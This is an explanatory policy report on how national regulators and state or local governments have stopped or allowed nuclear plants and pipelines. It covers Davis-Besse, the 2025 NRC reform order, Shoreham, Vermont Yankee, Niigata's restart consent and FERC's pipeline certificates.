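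The NRC's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, reconstructed what happened next in *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* (2002). On November 16, the director of the NRC's reactor office sent his superiors a draft order to close the plant by December 31. He wrote that the NRC could not assure adequate protection of the public without the inspections. The agency's lawyers had no objection, and the commissioners received the draft on November 21.

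About six days later, a senior manager told FirstEnergy's president about the draft and asked whether the company could do anything to persuade the NRC not to issue it. That afternoon, FirstEnergy offered to shut down by February 16, run the reactor seven degrees cooler until then, and have an operator ready to respond to a leak.

On November 28, between 12 and 16 NRC staff met and voted twice. The first vote was between FirstEnergy's offer and the shutdown order, and three people chose the order. The manager running the meeting then asked a narrower question, whether a nozzle was likely to blow out before February 16, and everyone agreed it was not. The director dropped the order the next day. Nobody kept minutes, and the NRC took a year to send FirstEnergy its written reasons.

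The plant shut down on February 16, and workers found 24 cracks in five nozzles, about what the staff had predicted. In early March they also found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the lid beside one nozzle, which nobody had predicted. Boric acid in the leaking water had eaten through the lid's six inches of steel, down to a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) that the lining was bulging slightly and showed signs of cracking. If it had burst and the backup systems had also failed, the core would probably have melted.

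The Inspector General concluded that the NRC had allowed the delay largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. Reducing unnecessary regulatory burden was one of the NRC's official goals at the time, and the staff had openly weighed the company's costs. Many staff members said they would not act against a plant without absolute proof of a violation, although the rules let them act whenever they lacked reasonable assurance of safety. GAO called this a Catch-22, because only a shutdown could produce the proof the staff wanted before ordering one. An order may not have been necessary, since FirstEnergy's president told the Inspector General that the company would have closed the plant voluntarily if the NRC had telephoned and asked.

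The commissioners rejected nearly all of this. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (2003), chairman Richard Meserve wrote on their behalf that the staff had considered costs only after agreeing that the delay was safe. He pointed out that the cracks matched the staff's predictions. He called it "Monday-morning quarterbacking" to judge the decision by a cavity that no one knew about at the time. GAO found no records to support or refute the Inspector General's claim about financial motives.

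The staff did not knowingly accept the cavity, as Meserve says, but their risk estimate was weak. They put the yearly chance of a nozzle failure that drains cooling water at about 1 in 50, and the chance that such a failure would damage the core at 1 in 370, for a combined yearly risk of core damage of about 1 in 18,500. Experts hired by GAO thought this estimate was too low, mainly because it left out corrosion. GAO said that even this estimate exceeded the risk the agency usually accepts, which the NRC (2004) disputed.

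The delay also added only about seven weeks to a danger that had been growing for years. Inspectors had seen boric acid on the lid and clogged air filters but did not recognize what they meant. The NRC rated FirstEnergy a good performer, so it inspected the plant less. According to Inspector General Hubert Bell's *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry* (2004), Samuel Collins, a senior NRC manager, later acknowledged in a memo that the agency's activities during the plant's April 2000 refueling showed "an institutional failure".

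Davis-Besse is a discouraging test of a central stop order. The NRC had the authority to close the plant and no other body stood in its way, but it held back because a closure would immediately cost FirstEnergy money, while the danger was inferred from other plants. If any one person at the staff meeting could have ordered the stop, the plant would have closed on time, but that rule would also close many sound plants. An Ohio regulator with the same power might have done no better, because it would have relied on much the same data and FirstEnergy was warning that a shutdown could hurt northwestern Ohio's winter electricity supply.

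France had already required thorough inspections of these nozzles, and Japan had replaced the lids it thought most likely to crack. Foreign regulators therefore had the information needed to correct the NRC, but they had no authority in Ohio.

Once the NRC recognized its mistake, it could make corrections at every American plant. It required better inspections, and many owners installed new lids made with more resistant alloys, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*. It also fined FirstEnergy more than $5 million, its largest fine ever, and kept the plant closed until 2004. But it rejected GAO's advice to write guidance on when to shut a plant down.

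### The 2025 order

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, which aims to raise US nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050. It told the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and on extensions for existing ones within a year. It enforces these deadlines by capping the hourly fees the NRC can charge applicants. It also told the agency to reconsider its radiation standards, cut its outside panel of safety experts to the legal minimum, and make its oversight of existing reactors less burdensome.

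Although a deadline does not by itself lower a safety standard, reviewers who run out of time must either refuse an application or approve it with questions still open, and the rest of the order encourages approval.

The NRC had to rewrite its regulations with the White House budget office and a team from the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting initiative. The NRC is formally independent, but a separate 2025 order extended White House review of regulations to independent agencies, so the White House can now hold up an NRC safety rule. In June 2025, Trump fired commissioner Christopher Hanson, who said that the president gave no cause.

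The order set November 23, 2026 as the deadline for the final rules. The NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* listed 28 rules in March 2026, three of which were already complete. The biggest were proposed only months before the deadline. Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, described a 553-page proposal in July on how companies site, license and build reactors. In September the agency proposed a further overhaul of licensing and oversight, according to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*.

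Several narrower rules became final in the autumn. The NRC now aims to finish most contested hearings, which often took years, in about a year and the simplest in six months, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). Hearings will start before the staff have finished their technical review. Another rule limits the expert panel, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, to novel and safety-significant issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). That may be a sensible use of scarce experts, but the trouble at Davis-Besse came from an old design and a familiar acid, and one NRC engineer said that corrosion of the lid "was not on the radar screen".

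The most contested change is the proposal to drop ALARA, which requires operators to stay below the dose limits and to keep lowering doses where they reasonably can (Pappas 2026, *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*). The limits would not change, and NRC chairman Ho Nieh told reporters that the agency was "just removing the ambiguity" (McDermott 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power*). Pappas reports that people near nuclear facilities could receive higher doses. By late August the NRC was preparing to abandon the rule (Brumfiel 2026, *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*). If it does, the *Northern States* decision will prevent any state from keeping the rule for its own reactors.

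Some developers can now test a reactor without an NRC license. In August 2025 the Department of Energy chose 11 projects for a pilot program in which the department itself authorizes test reactors. Antares's reactor was the first in the program to reach criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by Trump's deadline of July 4, 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *First criticality for US microreactor under DOE programme* (2026). The Department of Energy (2026) counted four that reached criticality by that date. In November it cleared a test reactor in Texas for unrestricted operation, less than 15 months after Oklo broke ground, according to World Nuclear News' *US test reactor cleared for operations* (2026).

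The Department of Energy inherited the AEC's promotional work, so under the pilot program one agency again both promotes reactors and judges their safety. This may be a tolerable risk for small test reactors, but it matters more when a company wants to sell the design. Trump's order told the NRC not to revisit risks that the department had already addressed. The NRC's final rule, issued in October, is more cautious. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), applicants may reuse the department's test data, but they must identify any differences in design, site or hazards, and the NRC still makes its own evaluation. An error in the department's tests could still mislead both agencies.

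### Whether slow licensing costs lives

Trump makes a serious argument in his order that the NRC guards against tiny radiation risks and ignores the pollution from other power plants. If a review delays a reactor by a year, other plants generate that year's electricity, and if they burn coal, their soot kills people. A reactor in normal operation kills almost no one. Nobody can name the people the delay killed, and no one holds the NRC responsible for them. Its officials would have to answer for an accident, however, so they have an incentive to review too slowly.

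A faster license saves fewer lives if the reactor replaces gas plants, which now supply much of the new demand for power, than if it replaces coal plants, which pollute the air far more. The number also depends on whether licensing is the main delay. The owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied in 2008 for licenses for its two newest reactors, the first to get combined licenses. They received the licenses in 2012, but the first unit did not enter commercial service until 2023. An 18-month review would have cut about two and a half years from those fifteen.

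A bad accident can also cause deaths by keeping dirtier plants running. After the Fukushima meltdowns in 2011, Japan gradually shut down all its reactors, including those the tsunami had not hit, and burned more coal and gas to replace the lost power.

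## Nuclear plants stopped by states, counties and governors

The courts barred states from regulating radiation safety but left them their ordinary powers over electricity. A state could still decide whether its residents needed a new power plant, where it could be built and what customers would pay for it. Over the next two decades, opponents used these powers against nuclear plants.

### California's ban on new reactors

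In June 1976, California's voters rejected Proposition 15, which would have restricted nuclear plants mainly on safety grounds. Days earlier, the legislature had passed three milder laws as an alternative. One barred new reactors until the state's energy commission found that the federal government had approved a proven way to permanently dispose of spent (used) reactor fuel, which stays dangerously radioactive for many thousands of years.

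The official reason for the ban was economic. Reactors keep their spent fuel in pools of water. If no permanent site for it opened, the pools would fill, and utilities might have to close plants that customers were still paying for. Pacific Gas & Electric and another utility sued, arguing that the real reason was fear of radiation.

In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld California's ban on new nuclear plants. It held that the federal government controls safety and the "nuclear" side of power generation, while states decide economic questions such as need, land use and rates. A state ban based on safety would therefore be void, but the Court accepted California's "avowed economic" purpose without settling whether it was the real one. Justice Byron White wrote that legislators' motive is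 hard to establish because they vote for the same bill for different reasons. He also thought the inquiry was pointless, since any state could keep reactors out by finding them too expensive. The outcome surprised many observers, according to the Environmental Law Reporter (1983).

Under this ruling, if two states passed the same ban, courts would strike down only the one whose legislators admitted to worrying about accidents. A worried legislature therefore does best to argue about cost, so it hires economists instead of engineers, and nobody has to test whether the reactors are dangerous. The ruling also gives states a poor safety veto, because they may refuse a reactor for being too expensive but not for being dangerous. A review of costs would catch some dangerous plants, since a reactor that keeps breaking down is a bad investment, but it would miss others.

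Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by John Paul Stevens, thought states should also be free to refuse reactors for safety reasons. He reasoned that a state's refusal to allow any reactors, unlike setting its own radiation limits, does not interfere with the federal rules for building them. The majority answered that a safety ban would contradict the federal judgment that reactors can be safe enough.

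A year later, in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Court held that federal law did not bar an Oklahoma jury from awarding punitive damages against a nuclear fuel company after plutonium contaminated one of its workers. So a state can still act on safety by making companies pay for radiation injuries, although it cannot set its own radiation limits to prevent them.

California was right that disposal would take a long time. The NRC predicted in 1984 that a permanent site would open by about 2009, and the United States still has none. But the economic forecast behind the ban was mostly wrong, because utilities moved older fuel into steel and concrete casks beside their reactors and kept the reactors running. The ban probably stopped few reactors in its first decades, since American utilities stopped ordering them in the late 1970s. It also exempted plants already under construction, including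 Diablo Canyon, which the legislature voted in 2022 to keep open until 2030.

### Shoreham, New York

The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) planned its Shoreham reactor in the 1960s. LILCO expected to open it by 1973 for $65 million to $75 million, according to Newsday's *Nuclear plants not clean energy*. LILCO finished the plant in 1984 at more than 80 times the budget, according to the Los Angeles Times' *N.Y. A-Plant Is Abandoned Before Opening*.

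Suffolk County, where the plant stood, cooperated at first and approved an emergency plan in 1978. The NRC did not yet require a workable plan for the surrounding area before it licensed a reactor. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and officials had no good plan for evacuating people. Congress and the NRC then required a workable emergency plan before a reactor could receive an operating license. Because the county ran the police and many of the roads, this requirement gave it something close to a veto over a federal license, though no law explicitly granted one.

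The county spent about $600,000 on experts to study an evacuation. Long Island is narrow, and people who lived east of the plant would have had to drive toward it to get off the island. The county also expected many people outside the official ten-mile planning zone to flee and jam the roads. In February 1983 its legislature voted 15 to 1 that no plan could protect residents, and it ended all planning. The county was acting openly on safety, but it avoided the legal problem California had faced because it set no radiation rule and only declined to provide its own police and services.

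LILCO then wrote a plan in which its own employees would direct traffic. The state, the county and the town of Southampton sued, and in 1985 a state judge ruled that a private company had no power to do so. The county refused to take part in a drill of the plan, according to a memo by John Roberts, then a White House lawyer and now Chief Justice (Roberts (1986), *Shoreham Nuclear Plant*). The Federal Emergency Management Agency held the drill without the county in February 1986.

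In 1987 the NRC changed its rules so that it could license a reactor based on the utility's own emergency plan, assuming that local officials would do their best in a real accident. Police would almost certainly respond to a meltdown, but officers who had never practiced an evacuation would probably run it badly. In 1988 President Reagan ordered federal agencies to fill in wherever local governments refused to plan.

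Meanwhile, in 1986, the New York State legislature created the Long Island Power Authority, which could buy LILCO's shares or assets and close Shoreham, according to the New York State Comptroller's *Disposition of the Shoreham Nuclear Power Plant*. LILCO was short of money, and the county had sued it for racketeering, alleging that it lied to state regulators to win rate increases. In February 1989 the two sides settled, and a lawyer for the customers recommended accepting a $400 million rate reduction, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Utility Settles Racketeering Suit* (1989).

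The same month, LILCO agreed to hand Shoreham to the state for one dollar. Six weeks later, the NRC gave the plant a full operating license. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #74*, the New York Daily News compared the licensing to a farewell party for the Titanic after the iceberg.

LILCO put Shoreham's cost at $5.6 billion. Newsday reports that the settlement left customers to pay most of the bill, which had grown to $6 billion by 1994. LILCO had a little over a million customers, so each paid thousands of dollars for a plant that never ran commercially. A reactor of Shoreham's size would have produced roughly 5 to 6 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Long Island kept burning oil and gas instead.

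Seabrook, a reactor in New Hampshire, faced a very similar dispute but was allowed to open. Part of its ten-mile emergency planning zone lay in Massachusetts, where Governor Michael Dukakis refused to join the planning. The NRC used its new rule to license Seabrook in 1990, although the delay had already helped bankrupt the plant's main owner. New Hampshire supported the plant, and no state offered to buy it. Refusing to plan could delay a reactor at enormous cost to its owner, but Shoreham closed because the state bought it.

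### Vermont Yankee

Vermont Yankee started up in 1972, and its federal license and state permission both ran until March 2012. In 2006 Vermont passed Act 160, which required the legislature's approval for the plant to operate after that date, so either chamber could close the plant by not acting.

In January 2010 the plant's owner, Entergy, found radioactive tritium leaking into the groundwater. The leak came from buried pipes, though company officials had told the state that the plant had no buried pipes carrying radioactive material. The next month the state Senate voted 26 to 4 against continued operation. The NRC considered the leak no threat to public health and renewed the license for 20 years in March 2011.

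Entergy sued, and in January 2012 Judge Garvan Murtha ruled that the plant could keep running because the state had passed its laws out of concern for safety, according to Power Magazine's *State Has No Authority to Shutter Vermont Yankee Reactor, Federal Court Rules*. A federal appeals court agreed in August 2013 that the Atomic Energy Act preempted both Act 160 and an earlier law on storing spent fuel (Justia's *Entergy Nuclear Vermont Yankee v. Shumlin* (2013)).

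The appeals judges examined what legislators had said, which the Supreme Court had declined to do in the California case. When someone told Senator Ann Cummings, who chaired the finance committee, that federal law preempted safety rules, she replied, "OK, let's find another word for safety," according to *State does not have authority to shut down Vermont Yankee*, a report in the local newspaper The Commons. Judge Christopher Droney called such remarks part of a consistent effort to "obfuscate the record".

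California's law applied to every future reactor and came with a detailed economic report, while Vermont's applied to one running plant and set no standard for the legislature to apply. Vermont also no longer set the price of most of the plant's power, which made a claim to be protecting customers less believable. But the state lost partly because its legislators had discussed their real concern on the record. A legislature with the same motives but better legal coaching might have closed the plant.

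Less than two weeks after the appeals ruling, Entergy announced that it would close Vermont Yankee anyway. Cheap natural gas had pushed down the price of electricity, and the plant was expensive to maintain. The plant shut down in December 2014, 33 months after the state's deadline.

### Fukushima and the ministry that regulated itself

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry promoted nuclear power and, from 2001, housed the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), which regulated the reactors. The United States had ended a similar arrangement in 1975, when it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission.

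In March 2011 a tsunami cut the power at the Tokyo Electric Power Company's (TEPCO's) Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. Japan's parliament, the Diet, appointed a commission to find out why, the first independent inquiry it had ever chartered. The commission's ten members held 900 hours of hearings, and its report, NAIIC (2012), described the relationship between TEPCO and its regulator, NISA, as "regulatory capture", according to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*.

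The commission found that NISA and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the plant's ground level could cut off all power. NISA left it to TEPCO to respond, and TEPCO did too little. NISA also knew about an American requirement, adopted after the September 11 attacks, that plants be able to cool their reactors after losing much of their equipment. It never told Japanese companies about the requirement, and the commission thought that telling them might have prevented the accident. American regulators had likewise done little with French and Japanese findings about cracked nozzles before Davis-Besse.

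A governor had challenged this system once before. In 2002 the public learned that TEPCO had falsified inspection records for years and that NISA had given the company the whistleblower's name. Eisaku Sato, the governor of Fukushima Prefecture, withdrew his consent to a plan to use fuel containing plutonium at the plant. By the following spring TEPCO had idled all 17 of its reactors for inspection. But a later governor accepted the fuel in 2010, and neither governor got TEPCO to build a higher sea wall.

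In 2012 Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), which is independent of the ministry, and the new agency issued much stricter standards the next year. By June 2026, companies had restarted only 15 of the 54 reactors Japan had before the accident (Yamaguchi 2026, *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws*).

### The consent of governors

No Japanese law requires a governor to approve a restart. Utilities have agreements to consult the prefectures and towns that host their plants about major changes. Since 2011 the national government has also asked governors for their "understanding" before a restart. A company could legally go ahead without it, but none has. One that did would lose the goodwill of officials whose help it needs, including with evacuation, which is largely the job of prefectures and towns. The NRA's safety review does not cover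 evacuation plans, so the governor's decision is the main opportunity to insist on better ones.

The longest test of this custom was at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in Niigata Prefecture, the world's largest nuclear plant. TEPCO owns it too, and Niigata gets little of the electricity. The NRA cleared units 6 and 7 in December 2017, according to World Nuclear News' *Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 resumes commercial operation*, but the governor's consent took eight more years.

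The NRA itself caused part of that delay. In 2021 it banned the plant from operating after discovering serious security failures, including one in which a worker entered the control room with a colleague's identity card. It lifted the ban in December 2023. Meanwhile, Niigata ran its own inquiries into the Fukushima accident, and its technical committee then reviewed 22 safety questions about the plant. According to Niigata Prefecture's summary of the restart debate, in February 2025 the committee found no particular safety problem on 18 of them and did not dispute the NRA's judgment on the other four.

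The government asked Governor Hideyo Hanazumi for consent in March 2024. His June 2024 appeal to the government focused on conditions outside the plant. A snowstorm in December 2022 had stranded vehicles on a national highway for 38 hours, and an earthquake on the nearby Noto Peninsula in January 2024 had wrecked houses and roads. Japan's emergency plans tell people who live between 5 and 30 kilometers from a plant to stay indoors at first, which they can't do if their houses have collapsed.

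TEPCO pledged $641 million of local investment, according to ESG News' *Japan Approves Restart Of World's Largest Nuclear Plant After Niigata Vote*. That is about what the company expected to earn from running the two reactors for one extra year. The German broadcaster DW reported an October 2025 survey in which 60% of residents said the conditions for a restart had not been met, and nearly 70% were worried about TEPCO running the plant.

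On November 21, 2025, Hanazumi agreed to the restart if the government committed to seven requests, including faster work on evacuation routes and shelters, closer supervision of TEPCO, and wider eligibility for government grants to areas near power plants. He said that "vague anxieties" were not enough to halt a restart, according to JAIF, the Japanese nuclear industry's association. Earlier that year, more than 140,000 residents had signed a petition for a referendum, which the prefectural assembly rejected. Hanazumi instead asked the assembly for a vote of confidence and promised to resign if it refused, according to Argus' *Japan's Niigata assembly backs Tepco's nuclear return* (2025). The assembly backed the governor on December 22.

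TEPCO started unit 6 on January 21, 2026, and stopped it within hours when a control rod alarm sounded. A damaged electrical part caused another stop in March. The reactor entered commercial operation on April 16 and was still running in November.

The promised safety work outside the plant has moved more slowly. Niigata identified 88 places on its evacuation roads that need work, such as slopes that could collapse and bridges that aren't strong enough against earthquakes. By September 2026 it had finished none and had started construction at seven, according to the Japanese newspaper report 日本時事新聞's *柏崎刈羽原発の再稼働で新潟県が確認した7項目、国が進捗を報告* (2026). The prefecture aims to finish 82% of such work by March 2030. Work had begun on 24 of about 50 planned shelters, but most of it was still design. The national team that supervises TEPCO had met twice in 2026. At the second meeting, which lasted 20 minutes,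 it heard about two new security lapses.

Unit 7 still cannot run because TEPCO missed the October 2025 deadline for its backup facility, which every Japanese reactor must have to keep it under control after a terrorist attack. In November 2026 the company found uneven concrete in the backup facilities for units 6 and 7. Haberler's Turkish-language report *Japonya'da Kaşiwazaki-Kariwa 7. reaktörün faaliyeti bir yıldan fazla gecikecek* (2026) puts the further delay at more than a year, which would move unit 7's restart past August 2030.

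### What the vetoes caught and what they cost

Local officials did best on matters that the national regulator left to others. Suffolk County worked out what evacuating Long Island would involve soon after the NRC first required such planning, and Niigata raised the problem of evacuating on snowbound roads, which the NRA's review did not cover. Fukushima showed that these concerns were serious. About 160,000 people fled, and the NRC advised Americans within 50 miles of the plant to leave, although its evacuation planning zone for U.S. plants extends only about 10 miles. A 50-mile circle around Shoreham would take in nearly all of Long Island east of New York City.

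None of the four governments found an engineering defect in a reactor that the national regulator had missed. Niigata's committee investigated most thoroughly and ended up deferring to the NRA. Vermont did find that the plant's owner had given the state false information about the plant's pipes. That should matter a great deal to a regulator that depends on a company for data, as Davis-Besse had shown, but the state could not openly cite it as a reason to close the plant.

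Niigata's veto was also weaker than it looked, because the governor could bargain with his consent only once. Hanazumi gave it in return for promises, and the reactor was running before workers had repaired any of the 88 places. If he had waited for the repairs, the reactor would have stayed shut into the 2030s, and Japan would have burned more imported fuel.

The governor's request for more grants raises the question of capture. People who live with a risk have a fair claim to payment for it, and Niigata was getting about 12 billion yen in such grants in fiscal 2026. But government grants and company investment also give a prefecture a reason unrelated to safety to approve a restart. Niigata's officials were under less direct influence than NISA's had been, because they held public hearings and answered to voters, though voters had no direct say on the restart.

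The costs varied widely. California's ban and Vermont's law cost little beyond legal fees, because new reactors were already being stopped, and old ones closed, for other reasons. Shoreham cost billions because the county refused when the plant was nearly complete. Refusing in 1970 would have saved its residents most of that money. At Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, TEPCO loaded fuel into unit 7 in April 2024 and might have run it for more than a year before the deadline for the backup facility. If each reactor earns TEPCO about 50 billion yen a year, waiting for consent cost the company something like 65 billion yen, or about $400 million, on that unit alone.

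### Stopping a plant that is already running

All four governments had far more power over a reactor that was not yet operating. Only Vermont tried to close a running commercial plant, and it lost in court. In Japan, Satoshi Mitazono, who became governor of Kagoshima Prefecture in 2016, asked the Kyushu Electric Power Company to shut down its two reactors at Sendai immediately. The company refused, and he had no legal power to force it. Japanese reactors shut down for regular inspections, as unit 6 at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa is due to do in April 2027, but by custom a routine restart does not need new local consent.

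State and local governments have closed running plants in other ways. Voters in Sacramento, California, were able to close the Rancho Seco reactor in 1989 because their public utility owned it. New York State refused a water quality certificate to Indian Point, a plant north of New York City that Entergy also owned. After years of litigation, Entergy agreed to close the plant, and its last reactor stopped in 2021. The company also blamed low electricity prices, so it is uncertain how much the state contributed to the closure. The state's formal objection concerned fish and river water, but Governor Andrew Cuomo had long argued that the plant was too dangerous to have so close to the city.

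Judges have occasionally had more power than governors to stop reactors. In March 2016 a court in Otsu, Japan, ordered a running reactor at the Takahama plant to shut down because it doubted that the operator had shown the plant to be safe. A higher court reversed the order a year later.

National regulators can stop a plant directly, but they too come under pressure to keep it open. In 2020 Kyushu Electric had to shut down a running reactor at Sendai because it had missed the deadline for its backup facility. In 2026 the NRA extended the deadlines for reactors that had not yet passed theirs, and at least one avoided a shutdown as a result, according to *Japan verlängert die Fristen für Anti-Terror-Anlagen in Atomkraftwerken* (Ziegler, 2026).

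The five-year deadline for building anti-terrorism facilities now runs from when a reactor passes its final checks before operation, instead of from when the NRA approves its detailed design. For unit 6 at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, this moves the deadline from September 2029 to April 2031, according to 日本時事新聞's *柏崎刈羽原発のテロ対策施設、工事工程を見直しへ* (2026). Before it found the uneven concrete, TEPCO had provisionally planned to finish in September 2031. On that schedule, the reactor would have had to stop for about two years under the old deadline, compared with about five months under the new one. The NRA said it had taken account of how long reviews and construction take. Niigata's governor had already consented to the restart, and the custom of seeking local consent gave the prefecture no veto over the change.

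## Pipelines: federal certificates for gas, state permits for oil and carbon dioxide

A gas pipeline that crosses state lines needs FERC's approval, while an oil or carbon dioxide pipeline has to satisfy each state it crosses. It may also need federal permits for particular spots, such as a river crossing, but no federal agency decides on the whole route. The two systems are easier to compare than most because the pipes and the farmland are much the same.

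### One certificate for gas

The United States has more than 300,000 miles of gas transmission lines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Interstate Natural Gas Pipeline Siting*. Under the Natural Gas Act of 1938, a company that wants to build a new interstate line needs a "certificate of public convenience and necessity" from FERC. Since 1947 the certificate has also given the company eminent domain, the power to take land at a price set by a court, so landowners on the route can dispute the price but can't block the pipeline.

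FERC almost never rejects a gas pipeline. A 2017 report by the energy consultant Susan Tierney found that it had rejected two of about 400 applications since 1999, according to DeSmog's *FERC, Which Rejected 2 Gas Pipelines Out of 400 Since 1999* (2017). One was the Pacific Connector line in Oregon, which FERC turned down in 2016 because the developer had shown little evidence that anyone needed it. FERC approved the line in 2020.

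This rate doesn't prove capture. Companies talk to FERC's staff before they apply, and they may move a route or drop a weak project then. FERC also chose in 1999 to leave the question of need largely to the market, so a company with signed customers usually passes that test. The economist Jeff Makholm thinks this was wise, and in Mondaq's *When FERC Saved Its Most Successful Action in History* he credits FERC's reforms for American gas prices that are a third to a fifth of Europe's. Cheap shale gas surely explains a lot of that gap, but the gas needed pipelines to reach customers.

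The market test works badly when the customer and the pipeline have the same owner. The Spire STL pipeline, near St. Louis, had one committed customer, a sister company. In 2021 a federal appeals court threw out its certificate because FERC had dismissed evidence of self-dealing. But the line had been running since 2019, and the local gas utility had come to depend on it. FERC therefore let it keep operating and approved it again in 2022.

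FERC (2022) tried to examine need more closely, in a new policy that gave less weight to contracts and more to landowners' interests. The industry and several senators objected, and within weeks FERC downgraded the policy to a draft and returned to its 1999 policy.

### Building while opponents wait

When one agency decides alone, the courts are the main way to correct its mistakes, and for years FERC could keep opponents out of court. Anyone who objects to a certificate must ask FERC to reconsider before suing. If FERC does not act within 30 days, the law treats the request as denied and the objector can sue. FERC usually responded with a "tolling order," which gave it more time without deciding anything and prevented the objector from suing. Meanwhile the certificate stayed in force, and the company could use it to take land and, with FERC's permission, start construction.

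Landowners in Pennsylvania went through this with Atlantic Sunrise, an expansion that included nearly 200 miles of new pipe. FERC approved the project in February 2017 and answered their objections with a tolling order in March. A judge let the company onto their land in August, and FERC allowed construction in September. FERC did not rule on the objections until December, when it rejected them.

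Judge Patricia Millett of the federal appeals court in Washington called the system "Kafkaesque". In June 2020, in *Allegheny Defense Project v. FERC*, the full court ruled that FERC could no longer use tolling orders to block lawsuits. The ruling did not help the landowners, because the court also upheld the certificate, and gas had been flowing across their land since October 2018.

A few weeks before the ruling, FERC had barred construction from starting while such objections were pending. It dropped this restriction in 2025 to get pipelines built faster. Opponents can now reach a court sooner than the Pennsylvania landowners did, but a company can again build while the judges are deciding.

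### The state veto over water

States keep one real veto over interstate gas lines, the same water quality certification that private hydropower dams need. The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Water Act Section 401* (2025) explains that Section 401 requires this certification for any federally licensed activity that may discharge into the country's waters. A pipeline that digs through streams usually needs it. The state can certify the project, attach conditions or refuse, and a refusal blocks the project even if FERC has approved it. A state that fails to act within a reasonable time, at most a year, loses the power to block the project or attach conditions under Section 401.

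New York used this veto against the Constitution Pipeline, which would carry gas about 125 miles from Susquehanna County, Pennsylvania, to Schoharie County, New York. FERC gave the project a conditional certificate in December 2014, but New York's environmental department refused the water certification in April 2016. The department said the company had not supplied information it needed to judge the damage to the approximately 250 streams on the route. The Washington Legal Foundation (2023), a pro-business legal group, complains that the review took nearly two and a half years.

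The refusal came too late for the Holleran family in Pennsylvania, who made maple syrup on land along the route. Weeks earlier, crews escorted by armed federal marshals had cut down hundreds of their trees for a pipeline the company never built.

A federal appeals court upheld New York's refusal in 2017. During the review, the company had withdrawn and resubmitted its application at the state's request to restart the one-year clock. In 2019, following a court ruling about dams in the West, FERC decided that resubmitting had not restarted the clock and that New York had missed its deadline. Six months later the pipeline's main owner, Williams, dropped the project anyway because it no longer expected a good enough return.

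Williams revived the project in 2025 with President Trump's support. In January 2026 New York's regulators accused the company of trying to "bypass critical environmental reviews", according to Oil & Gas Watch (2026), a news service of the Environmental Integrity Project. *FERC details plans for environmental review of Constitution gas line* (Anchondo, 2026) reports that FERC planned to publish its environmental review in late August. In October the Department of Energy offered the project up to $42 million under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant to support production for national security.

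At the start of December the Constitution Pipeline still lacked approval. The Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Advancing the Constitution Pipeline* (2026) argues that more gas would lower heating and electricity bills in the Northeast. Opponents reply that no utility has signed up for the gas and that data centers would end up burning it, according to Catskill Mountainkeeper's *After BAAJA, NY Electeds Must Stop Trump's Constitution Pipeline Giveaway* (2026). If they are right about the customers, the project would have trouble passing FERC's 1999 test.

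People along the route have had to live with the uncertainty. Tanja Konwinski's husband bought 82 acres in Schoharie County in 2023. She knew that Williams held a right of way across the land but had assumed that the refusal was final (Dalban, 2026, *As Trump Backs a Gas Pipeline*).

### PennEast and a change of mind in New York

A state can still use its water veto even when a pipeline company wins everything else. In 2018, FERC approved PennEast's planned 116-mile gas line from Pennsylvania into New Jersey. New Jersey owned or held conservation rights in about 40 parcels on the route and argued that a private company could not sue a state to take them. In *PennEast Pipeline Co. v. New Jersey* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled for the company, five to four. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the states had accepted federal eminent domain when they joined the Union, including when the government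 delegates that power to a private company.

Three months later PennEast canceled the line because, despite its power to take New Jersey's land, it still lacked the state water permits and certification it needed to build.

A state can also bargain with its veto. New York had repeatedly refused a water permit for another Williams project, which would bring more gas to New York City under the bay between New Jersey and Long Island. In April 2025 the Trump administration halted construction of a wind farm off the New York coast. It lifted the order a month later, and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum welcomed what he described as Governor Kathy Hochul's willingness to move forward on pipelines. Hochul denied making a deal. The state approved the pipeline in November 2025. A federal appeals court found that the regulators had justified the reversal, according to Law360's *2nd Circ. Backs NY Water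 Permit For Pipeline Project*.

The court's finding means the new decision was defensible on water quality grounds. The old refusals may have been too, since a reviewer with enough discretion can often support either answer. Political pressure on a governor can then decide the matter, and that pressure can come from the federal government as easily as from a company.

### A higher bar for refusal

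On December 3, 2026, Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which makes the water veto harder to use (White House, *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law*, 2026). The Senate had passed it 62 to 33 and the House 249 to 176 (Oil & Gas Watch, *Permitting 'reform' bill likely to accelerate construction of pipelines*, 2026). Its supporters included oil, gas and data center companies, and some Democrats who wanted more power lines for wind and solar farms.

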